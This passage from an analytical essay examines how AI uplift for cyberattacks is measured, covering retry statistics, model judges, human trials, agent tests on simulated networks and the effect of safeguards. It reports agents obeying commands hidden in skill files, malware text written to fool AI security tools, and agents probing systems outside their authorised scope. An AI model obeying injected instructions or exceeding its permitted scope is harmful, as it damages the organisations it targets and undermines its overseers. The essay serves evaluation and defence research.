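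The formula can also be too pessimistic, because real stages are not independent. A company that neglects one defence often neglects others. If an attack has a 95% chance of success at each stage against half of all targets and a 65% chance against the other half, the average at each stage is still 80%, but the overall success rate is about 44% instead of 33%. About 87% of the successes come from the easier half. This helps a criminal who will take any victim, but not an attacker who needs to break into one particular company.

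### What testing and retrying change

All these figures allow one try per stage. An attacker who can see that a stage has failed may try again, and with up to *k* independent tries the chance of passing it rises to

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A stage that succeeds 50% of the time on one try therefore succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time within three. An attack with five such stages succeeds about 3% of the time with one try per stage, and 51% of the time with up to three. Because retrying raises the success rate this much without the model getting better at any single try, agents that retry by themselves should be tested separately.

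That result depends on the attacker noticing every failure, the tries being independent, and a failed try not alerting the defender. If any one of these assumptions is false, the attacker does much worse.

| Five stages, 50% chance per try | Each stage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 50% | 3% |
| Three tries, all assumptions hold | 87.5% | 51% |
| Three tries, each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 78% | 29% |
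| Three tries, the attacker notices only half of the failures | 66% | 12% |
| Three tries, but each task is one the model can always do or never do | 50% | 3% |

Some failures are easier to notice than others. A compiler reports errors immediately, but ransomware that damages files beyond recovery appears to work until a victim pays and asks for the data back. The stealer that Unit 42 examined recorded success in its own log. A mid-level attacker might read the code or check what arrived at the server, but a novice has little to go by except the program's own messages.

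Independence can fail in either direction. A model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake every time, and Saha and Shukla had set their models to give identical answers to identical requests, so repeating a request would not have helped. Ahmed and colleagues give some figures for their defensive code, though not for malware. With one way of instructing GPT-5.5, 8 of 15 scenarios succeeded after one round of corrections and 11 after two. The other four still failed after five rounds, the maximum allowed. The second round had fixed three of the seven remaining scenarios. If each later round had the same three-in-seven chance of fixing a scenario, the chance of all four failing three more times would have been about 1 in 800. That method probably could not have solved those four, even with more attempts.

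But retries can also do better than independent tries, because error messages give the model information it can use to fix the code. With full support, Qwen3-Coder solved only 4 of the 15 defensive scenarios on its first try, but all 15 after three rounds of corrections. Four independent tries at the initial success rate would be expected to solve about 11. In each round, the researchers told the model what had gone wrong, for example by passing on compiler errors or describing what the program had failed to do. Someone without the researchers' expertise could paste in a compiler error just as easily, but might not be able to describe a subtler fault.

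An attacker who fails in public also alerts defenders, which can spoil later attempts, including those with new versions of the program. After their first test, Huang and colleagues uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, which shares what it receives with antivirus companies. About three months later, five of the six products recognised keyloggers that all six had missed. Two products also flagged some of a new batch of rewritten keyloggers on the first day.

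The assumptions hold best while the attacker is still writing the program on his own computer, where errors are often visible, tries cost almost nothing and no defender is watching. Retrying should therefore greatly raise success rates on rungs 2 to 4, and a first-attempt rate such as Saha and Shukla's 51% understates what a persistent user of the same models could achieve. All three assumptions are weaker inside a victim's network, so applying the jump from 3% to 51% to a whole attack would exaggerate what persistence can do there.

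### Using a second model as the judge

Running thousands of programs safely is slow, so researchers often ask another model to read the code and give a verdict. This approach confuses whether the code is malicious with whether it works. A broken stealer is still malicious, so a "malicious" verdict doesn't show whether the code reaches any rung above the first.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models, GPT-4.1 and 12 freely available ones, could tell malicious packages from safe ones. Packages are bundles of code that programmers download and reuse. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. F1 combines the share of malicious packages that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Most models caught most of the malicious packages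 but often flagged safe ones too. This part of the study used only 103 files, 10 of them malicious, so small differences between models mean little.

The same models were worse at explaining what malicious code did. On all 370 malicious packages, they scored 0.69 for naming the general type of behaviour and 0.48 for identifying its specific signs, and they sometimes reported behaviour that was not there. Ryan and colleagues recommend such models for initial sorting before human review. For anyone testing malware, rung 4 consists mostly of knowing what the code does.

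False alarms also matter more outside the test. The researchers estimate that the main public collection of Python packages has about 73 safe packages for every malicious one, while their test collection had ten. If a judge caught 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right in the test collection, but only about a fifth in the public one. A count of "AI-written malware" based on such verdicts could consist mostly of harmless code.

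Current models are surprisingly good at judging whether code works. In November 2026, Farrag had six small models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short, harmless Python and Java programs. After corrections to the answer key, the models accepted about 1% of the broken programs. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and repair any fault. In the earlier study that Farrag was checking, older models had rejected 42% and 61% of correct programs, respectively, based on the original answer key.

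The answer key needed correcting partly because models had rightly rejected some programs it marked as correct. Farrag searched the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and found unrecorded defects in 39 of them. A model had named the defect in 29 of those cases. A good judge can therefore catch faults that a weak set of tests misses, even though the tests run the code.

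Malware is harder for a model to judge. Farrag's models had a written statement of what each program should do, and the faults were in the few lines of code they were shown. Whether a stealer works depends on things a judge can't learn by reading its code: whether the server exists, whether the victim's computer has the right software and whether the antivirus product reacts. The malware's author may also try to fool the judge. FruitShell, one of the families on Google's list, contained text meant to get it past AI-based security tools. Earlier research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that model judges can agree fairly well with human scores on software tasks, but that the agreement varies from task to task. A model that judges ordinary code well may therefore judge malware poorly.

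Running the program in isolation deals with many of these problems because testers observe what it does instead of relying on opinion. This method also makes errors, mostly by missing things that work. Saha and Shukla's test machines had no network connection, and they think this is probably why they saw little data theft. Ahmed and colleagues had a similar problem with one of 50 real ransomware samples, which showed only part of its behaviour because it tried to fetch a component from a server that was no longer available. A tester who didn't know the sample's history might have judged it to be partly broken.

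*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) has a more extreme example. The researchers hid malicious commands in instruction files that coding agents read, then checked whether the agents obeyed. In one set of 471 trials, they counted 362 as successes, mainly because the agent had said it would run the command. But across the whole study, they could almost never confirm that a command had run, because the test set-up stopped each trial after 120 seconds, often before the command finished. They kept the success count separate from confirmed execution and recorded missing evidence as "no evidence observed".

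A model's verdict is most useful for deciding which samples to run first and for checking whether a test is valid. Evaluators should claim that a program does harm only if someone observed the harm during a run. When nothing happens in an isolated run, the evaluator should record the time limit and any missing services, because the same program might have worked with five more minutes and a server to connect to.

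## Measuring uplift in trials with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers give people of known skill the same attack to carry out, let some of them use AI, and compare how many in each group finish. Testing the code alone can show that a program works, but not how much better an attacker does with it.

The comparison is more reliable when the groups are more alike. If participants chose whether to use AI, the most skilled might choose it, and they would have done better anyway. Researchers therefore assign people at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

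In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 1,078 teams attempted 36 capture-the-flag challenges, practice hacking tasks in which the player retrieves a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. The 120 teams that used AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the 958 human-only teams, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams had weaker results, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Teams that arrive with a working agent may be more experienced or enthusiastic than the others, and the figures cannot separate those advantages from the agent's help, so the results fit the view that AI multiplies existing skill but do not establish it.

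Even with random assignment, a trial can underestimate uplift if people in the control group secretly use AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, because people in a control group with internet access can easily open a chatbot. Suppose that AI raises the completion rate from 30% to 48%, but a fifth of the control group secretly use it and get the full benefit. The control group's rate rises to about 34%, and the measured uplift falls from 18 percentage points to 14. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that people who cheated can admit it and researchers can exclude their data.

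Unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, participants can also tell which group they are in, because a chatbot is easy to distinguish from a search engine. Those who know they have been denied the better tool may give up sooner.

### Meta's trial in 2024

In 2024 Meta tested whether its own model, Llama 3 405B, helped people to hack (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). It recruited 62 employees, of whom 31 were offensive security experts and 31 had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with the search engine and the model. The attack had four phases, from finding out what the machine was running to taking full control of it. The study's leader checked each claimed phase against a record of what the person had typed.

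The non-experts completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. The experts completed 6% fewer with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed all four phases in either hour.

Wan and colleagues randomised the order of the machines, but everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. People might have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, or worse because the session had overrun into their next meeting. Letting half the participants start with the model would have balanced these effects. The "novices" were also fairly capable, since Meta accepted only people familiar with a Linux terminal, where the user types commands instead of clicking. Many were probably closer to the computing student with the broken script than to someone who cannot program.

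In a survey, most non-experts said the model had helped them, while most experts reported a negligible or negative effect. Llama 3 405B is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly useful for its method.

### The RAND trial

RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute avoided the main flaw in Meta's design by comparing separate groups. The 157 participants fell into two skill tiers, novice and technical, and Aguirre and colleagues assigned half of them to work with AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

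The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They formed three attack chains of different difficulty. Each chain contained a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed either of the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

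The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to an "execution" boost that would help at every step. This is consistent with beginners not knowing where to start. Results on later questions are harder to interpret because the people who reach them are no longer a random sample. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, they lower the AI group's pass rate on the second. Comparing pass rates could therefore understate how much AI helps with later steps.

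Models refused a query from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards working. That is the right test for someone who relies on an ordinary commercial chatbot, but it probably understates how much equally capable models without safeguards would help the same person. Meta had avoided refusals by using an unmoderated version of Llama.

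The results soon went out of date. By April 2026, RAND had tried the same challenges with newer models working as agents, which solved every one in under an hour (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Models have improved again since. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two that beat the UK institute's hardest simulated network, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

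### What "not statistically significant" means

Chatbots may have helped in RAND's trial even though the gap it found was not statistically significant. Researchers conventionally use that term when, if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed more than 5% of the time. A real effect can miss that threshold just because the trial is small.

Some assumed figures make the problem clearer. Suppose that the 157 participants divided evenly between the tiers, which would give about 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and that 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

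√(0.30 × 0.70 / 39 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 39) ≈ 0.109.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the uplift is

18 ± 21 percentage points,

or anything from −3 to +39. The interval includes zero, which is why the result is not significant. It also includes 30 points, which would double the novices' success rate. Values near the middle fit the data better than those at the ends, so the best guess would still be a substantial uplift, held with little confidence.

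With 39 people per group, a trial would detect a true gap of this size only about 38% of the time. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, a figure they call the power of the trial. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.18² ≈ 111,

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. That means 222 novices, more than the 157 people of all skill levels in RAND's trial. Small samples are common in this field: the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

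*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval instead of relying on a yes-or-no test. For new causal claims, it also sets a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the requirement in the example to about 189 people per group. The stricter threshold protects against false alarms but makes a trial even more likely to miss a real danger.

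The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. If technical participants finished 60% of the time without AI and 65% with it, again in groups of 39, the difference between the two uplifts would be 13 points, plus or minus 30. RAND's figures are therefore only weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and more skilled people.

The null result on the harder chains is more informative than the one on the easiest chain, which rules out very little. If none of about 78 people with AI had finished a harder chain, the true completion rate for similar people using those chatbots would very probably be below 4%, which would rule out a large uplift in completion.

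Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by counting the steps they complete. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.71, which excludes zero. A second analysis, based on the effect in each of the eight tasks, estimated a 59% chance that someone with the code would do better than someone without it. The interval for that estimate was 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks.

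The two analyses are consistent, since both suggest modest help, though the second is less precise. This study is also more relevant than RAND's to AI-written malware, because the AI helped by providing code. But completing an extra step helps an attacker little if they still can't finish the attack.

### Why the speed-up may mislead

Among the novices who completed a challenge in RAND's trial, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without. Among the technical participants who completed one, those with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Both also leave out everyone who failed, and because AI may change who fails, this could bias the comparison even in a larger sample.

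Suppose three novices in ten finish without AI, each in six hours. With AI, five in ten finish, and their average time is four hours, a 1.5-fold speed-up. That average could arise in very different ways.

| Invented case | The three who would have finished anyway | The two extra finishers | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rescues some people quickly | 6 hours each, no faster than before | 1 hour each | 4 hours |
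| AI helps everyone who finishes | 2 hours each, three times as fast | 7 hours each | 4 hours |

In the first case, AI does not speed up anyone who could already do the job. In the second, it speeds them up a lot, but including the slower newcomers hides half of the gain. The 2.2-fold figure could therefore be too high or too low for people who would have finished without AI. With the completion rates assumed earlier, it would also be based on only about 12 people who finished without AI and 19 who finished with it.

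Counting how many of the people who started have finished by each hour is safer, because it keeps those who fail in the comparison. Wan and colleagues used this kind of method for their main test and found no significant difference for non-experts (p = 0.34). They also reported that non-experts were about nine minutes faster per phase with the model, but that figure covers only people who reached the same phase both times.

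### Penetration testers with an AI agent

The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), found a much larger effect. It tested 40 penetration testers, who break into an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The trial sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience and gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Pairing people before randomising makes it less likely that one group gets most of the talent, which is a real risk with only 20 people in each.

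Every participant had eight hours to attack the same simulated company. Only one of its four network zones was reachable from outside, and participants started with a single address and a list of what they were allowed to test. The AI group used the coding agent Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts checked every reported weakness and scored its severity from 1 to 8 points.

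Yu and colleagues also had the same agent attempt the task once on its own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish all three scores (people alone, AI alone, and people with AI). Here, the three scores lead to a different conclusion from the usual two.

| | People alone | AI alone (one run) | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 |
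| Found weaknesses on the internal network | 3 of 20 | No | 13 of 20 |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 2 of 20 | Yes | 15 of 20 |

The person with AI outscored the person without it in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the people who directed an agent got past the outer zone, which the agent working alone did not, although people seemed to add nothing to the agent's score. They noticed when it was wasting time on a dead end, or told it to continue after it had concluded that no options remained. The agent worked alone in only one run, which is weak evidence of what it can do unaided, but it may have lacked judgement about where to look more than technical skill.

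The internal-access result is clear despite the small sample because the gap is large. It is 50 percentage points, plus or minus 26 if we treat the groups as independent. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes about 11 people per group, compared with 111 for the 18-point gap in the RAND example.

The two trials don't show that uplift tripled in a year, because Yu and colleagues used a newer model than RAND, an agent instead of a chatbot and a different task, and their participants were much more skilled. In each group of 20, 13 had at least sustained experience of independent testing, and all had worked on practical projects. They were mid-level attackers or better by the definition used here, so Yu and colleagues' trial is evidence that AI helps such people a lot. It cannot show whether a novice with the same agent would catch up with them or fall further behind.

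The result also depends heavily on one simulated company. Of the 13 AI users who got inside, 12 did so through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which no AI user managed to exploit. If the company had not run that application, the AI group's advantage might have been much smaller. Someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

The experts rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses that the AI group reported and about a fifth of those the other group reported. Some reports described a successful takeover that had not happened, or listed a weakness under the wrong machine. Experienced testers sometimes caught these errors, but novices would be less likely to notice them.

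Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, so refusals hindered their participants less than RAND's. Much stronger models were available by then, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra might give a different result.

### How volunteers differ from criminals

Researchers cannot recruit the criminal hackers they most want to study, so they use students, employees and paid volunteers. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that the tasks in a cybersecurity trial might not resemble real ones, in which case "who cares about the uplift". However, a difference between the trial and real crime would not change the uplift if it lowered scores by the same number of points with AI and without it.

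Uplift probably depends on how much time the attacker has. An attacker with several months could learn from tutorials much of what a chatbot explains on the first day, which would reduce the uplift. But he could also get better at using AI, which would increase it. The interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to show little uplift at first and perhaps to succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. An eight-hour trial is too short to show which effect is larger.

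RAND suspects that AI helps novices partly by encouraging them to keep going. If so, it should add less for someone who badly needs the money and would have kept going anyway. Meta's participants had a search engine and a machine with hacking software installed, but they could not buy anything better, so such a trial probably overstates uplift for a criminal who would have bought it.

A volunteer also cannot switch to an easier victim, as a criminal could, perhaps using AI to search faster. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes the study did not test.

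The volunteers also had an advantage over criminals because no defender was trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such defenders could hinder AI users more than other attackers. In the penetration-testing trial, the AI group took 505 actions against systems that were off limits, most of them by four people, compared with 8 for the group without AI. On a real network, that much stray activity could reveal an intruder.

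None of these volunteers had to collect a ransom or worry about arrest. A careless mistake that would only delay a volunteer may leave evidence that identifies a criminal, and his chatbot conversations could become part of that evidence.

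## Testing AI agents steered by people without hacking skill

A novice who uses a chatbot has to run the code himself and, when it fails, describe the failure well enough for the chatbot to correct it. A low-level attacker is by definition bad at this. An AI agent runs the code, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again without his help. A chatbot trial is therefore poor evidence of what the same novice could achieve with an agent, even one built on the same model.

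The novice still has to install the agent, give it a goal, notice when it is stuck and judge whether its claim of success is true. Yu and colleagues' penetration testers noticed when their agent was wasting time on a dead end, but a novice might not. RAND's second attempt at its own challenges gives some idea of how little steering an agent needs.

### RAND's challenges, tried again with agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The results describe AI as of April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot.

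The researchers operated the agent themselves. Their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. They don't give the number of runs in their summary, which matters because a model that fails half the time could easily succeed in a single run, but would succeed in all of ten runs only about once in a thousand times. The safest reading is that the agent could solve every challenge, but not necessarily every time.

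One model also built on another model's progress, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit half-repaired break-ins in the same way, which would make it harder to work out who was responsible for an attack. Starting from another model's progress also makes a test challenge look quicker and cheaper to complete than it is.

The comparison with the human trial supports the claim that challenges which had defeated both novices and technical people using 2025 chatbots no longer needed a skilled person at the keyboard by April 2026. It doesn't show how often novices would succeed against companies, because the targets were practice systems and the operators were researchers. Sperisen and colleagues go further, saying that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do such tasks. That is plausible, but researchers who keep their expertise out of the prompts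 can still use it to judge whether a silent agent is stuck or busy. A small trial giving the same agent to a few dozen real novices would settle the point. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a criminal case that fits the claim, in which the attacker often gave only vague prompts.

The comparison also can't separate the agent's effect from the model's, because RAND changed both. Other tests suggest that the software around a model matters a lot. In *Cyber Model Arena*, the security company Wiz's running comparison of hacking agents, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% with one agent program and 59% with Claude Code. The American defence contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their success in attacking a network, and Sonnet 5 came 15th. The company then paired it with better attack software, and the result cast doubt on the ranking,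 according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testers should assess the model, its software, its tools and its degree of autonomy together. One skilled developer could improve the results of many novices, because good agent software takes expertise to build but may take very little to use.

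### Attacks on whole practice networks

Capture-the-flag challenges usually test one skill each, so a model can solve many of them and still fail at a long attack. To test long attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network.

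AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Opus 4.6, the model RAND used in its re-test, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. ASD (2026), the Australian signals intelligence agency, attributed Mythos Preview's advance to its ability to link tasks together, since it was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks.

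A month later, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time with so few attempts. Completing Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because a single success is enough to prove that a model can do it.

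Both versions went by the name Mythos Preview, so a result for that model needs a date as well as a name.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all of its 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

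GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster than GPT-6 Astra. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the headline refers to the best run. Even the older model's median cost is less than half the $1,000 budget for an amateur on RAND's scale.

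Both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Mid-level attackers do not invent techniques, so in this respect the models surpassed them on this network, without human help.

The range was easier than AISI intended because a configuration mistake gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, although they had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

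### Which of these models a novice could use

For Zero Energy, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. A novice with an ordinary subscription gets the public version with safeguards on. The following table lists the main results and the model access used for each.

| Model | Practice network | Result | Who could use the version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
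| Claude Opus 4.6 (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, no completions | The public |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | The Last Ones | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled | Anyone, by download |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April and May 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 completions, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | Selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra (published December 2026) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Testers, with safeguards off |
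| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Testers, with safeguards off |

Safeguards make a large difference for closed models, which run on the developer's own computers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, the public GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It reserves a more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security professionals, and monitors them too. Attackers' success rate can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone, because an intrusion takes many requests and any refusal may stop it.

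The developer of a downloadable model can't monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's machine, and users can strip out the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, which a novice could download by then, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks at every level of difficulty. Opus 4.6 had solved RAND's challenges, but nobody has published a run of them with GLM-5.2.

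GLM-5.2 was further behind on practice networks, where it matched only the older Opus 4.5. A full-length run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI did not assume that downloadable models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's jump. But by August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, judged that a few closed models were no longer the only ones that could break into a weakly defended company network unaided.

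Publicly available models do well on easier tests. In Wiz's comparison, Gemini 4 Argon solved about 77% of what Wiz calls basic challenges, and Claude Opus 5 solved about 71%. A successful attack typically cost a few dollars and took minutes. Anthropic has since released the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

In the harder part of Booz Allen's ranking, the model had to break in from outside without a stolen password and then take control of the network. Only Mythos succeeded. It scored 80 overall, while Grok-4.5 scored 49, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and the downloadable GLM-5.2 37. The ranking did not include the Astra models, and the attack software that improved Sonnet 5's results might have improved those of other models. Still, the ranking suggests a wide gap in mid-2026 between Mythos, which was restricted, and the models a novice could get.

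### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer separate them. *Cybench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic runs 35 of them on its models. Opus 4.5 solved 89% at the first attempt, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. The last two differ in capability despite their equal scores, since only one of them could complete The Last Ones.

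Saturation also prevents measurements that depend on models failing. AISI estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, so AISI could not find the length at which it would start to fail.

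This happened even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the figure. The limit keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could achieve. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated GPT-5.3 Codex succeeds half the time on tasks 3.1 hours long with a budget of two million tokens, and on tasks 10.5 hours long with ten million.

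A saturated test can still show whether models have reached a given level, even though it no longer shows which model is best. If every model solves AISI's apprentice-level tasks, then models have passed that level on short tasks. Two models also solve most of the expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a success rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. However, these labels are only a rough guide to years of experience. AISI's July post puts apprentices at one to three years, while its December 2025 report put them at less than one.

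Harder tests can restore the ranking for a while. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones. Either way, the lower score probably better predicts how the model would do against a flaw nobody has written about yet.

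Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that use real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These scores clearly separate the two models. Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human difficulty labels do not rank tasks by how hard they are for a model. A model that solves "expert" tasks may therefore still fail at a task an apprentice finds easy.

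### Targets without defenders

Sceptics object that practice systems are known to be vulnerable and that nobody is defending them. An attacker targeting a real company doesn't know whether there is a way in, and a security team may stop them before they find one.

RAND replies that many real systems are vulnerable too, because their owners haven't installed security updates. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many of these systems "very soon, if not now". Novices used to need code from a better programmer even to exploit a publicly known flaw, but Claude Code can now write and run that code for them.

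Some evidence for this comes from outside practice ranges. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In another experiment, AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a real staging platform, where engineers try out changes. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

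These cases answer the part of the objection about known vulnerabilities, as does Zero Energy, where AISI had planted no attack route. They are most relevant to a criminal who will take any victim. If one company in fifty were weak enough for an agent to break into and each attempt cost $20, the attacker would spend about $1,000 per success, the limit of an amateur's budget on RAND's scale.

RAND's reply does not address the lack of defenders, since a company with an unpatched server may still monitor its network closely. In AISI's earlier ranges, models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team to respond to them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents in June against machines with security software, found that the agents could sometimes get past the software. But they left warning signs, struggled with long attacks once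 inside, and had results that varied a lot from run to run. The warning signs are consistent with the NCSC's finding that AI-driven attacks are noisy, but the test predates the Astra models.

A simple calculation shows how much defenders could change the results. Assume that a security team has a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and stopping him. An attack that takes *t* hours then succeeds with probability 0.95ᵗ. At the median times for Zero Energy, this gives

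0.95^15.4 ≈ 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.95^42.6 ≈ 11% for GPT-6 Astra.

Two models that tied at 100% would have very different success rates against active defenders, because the slower one gives them more time to detect it. Noise matters even more than speed. If the faster model were noisy enough to raise the hourly chance of detection to 20%, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. These detection rates are invented, and an agent might slow down or hide once it knew that someone was watching. Only a test with active defenders could measure the effects of speed and noise.

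Tests with active defenders could record how soon they noticed the agent, what it had taken by then and whether it got back in after they removed it. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes ranges in which one AI attacks while another defends. The company, which sells security products, argues that static tests, in which the target never responds, severely underestimate the risk. That could be true if an agent adapts to a defender better than a person does, but an attack would normally be easier against a target that doesn't respond.

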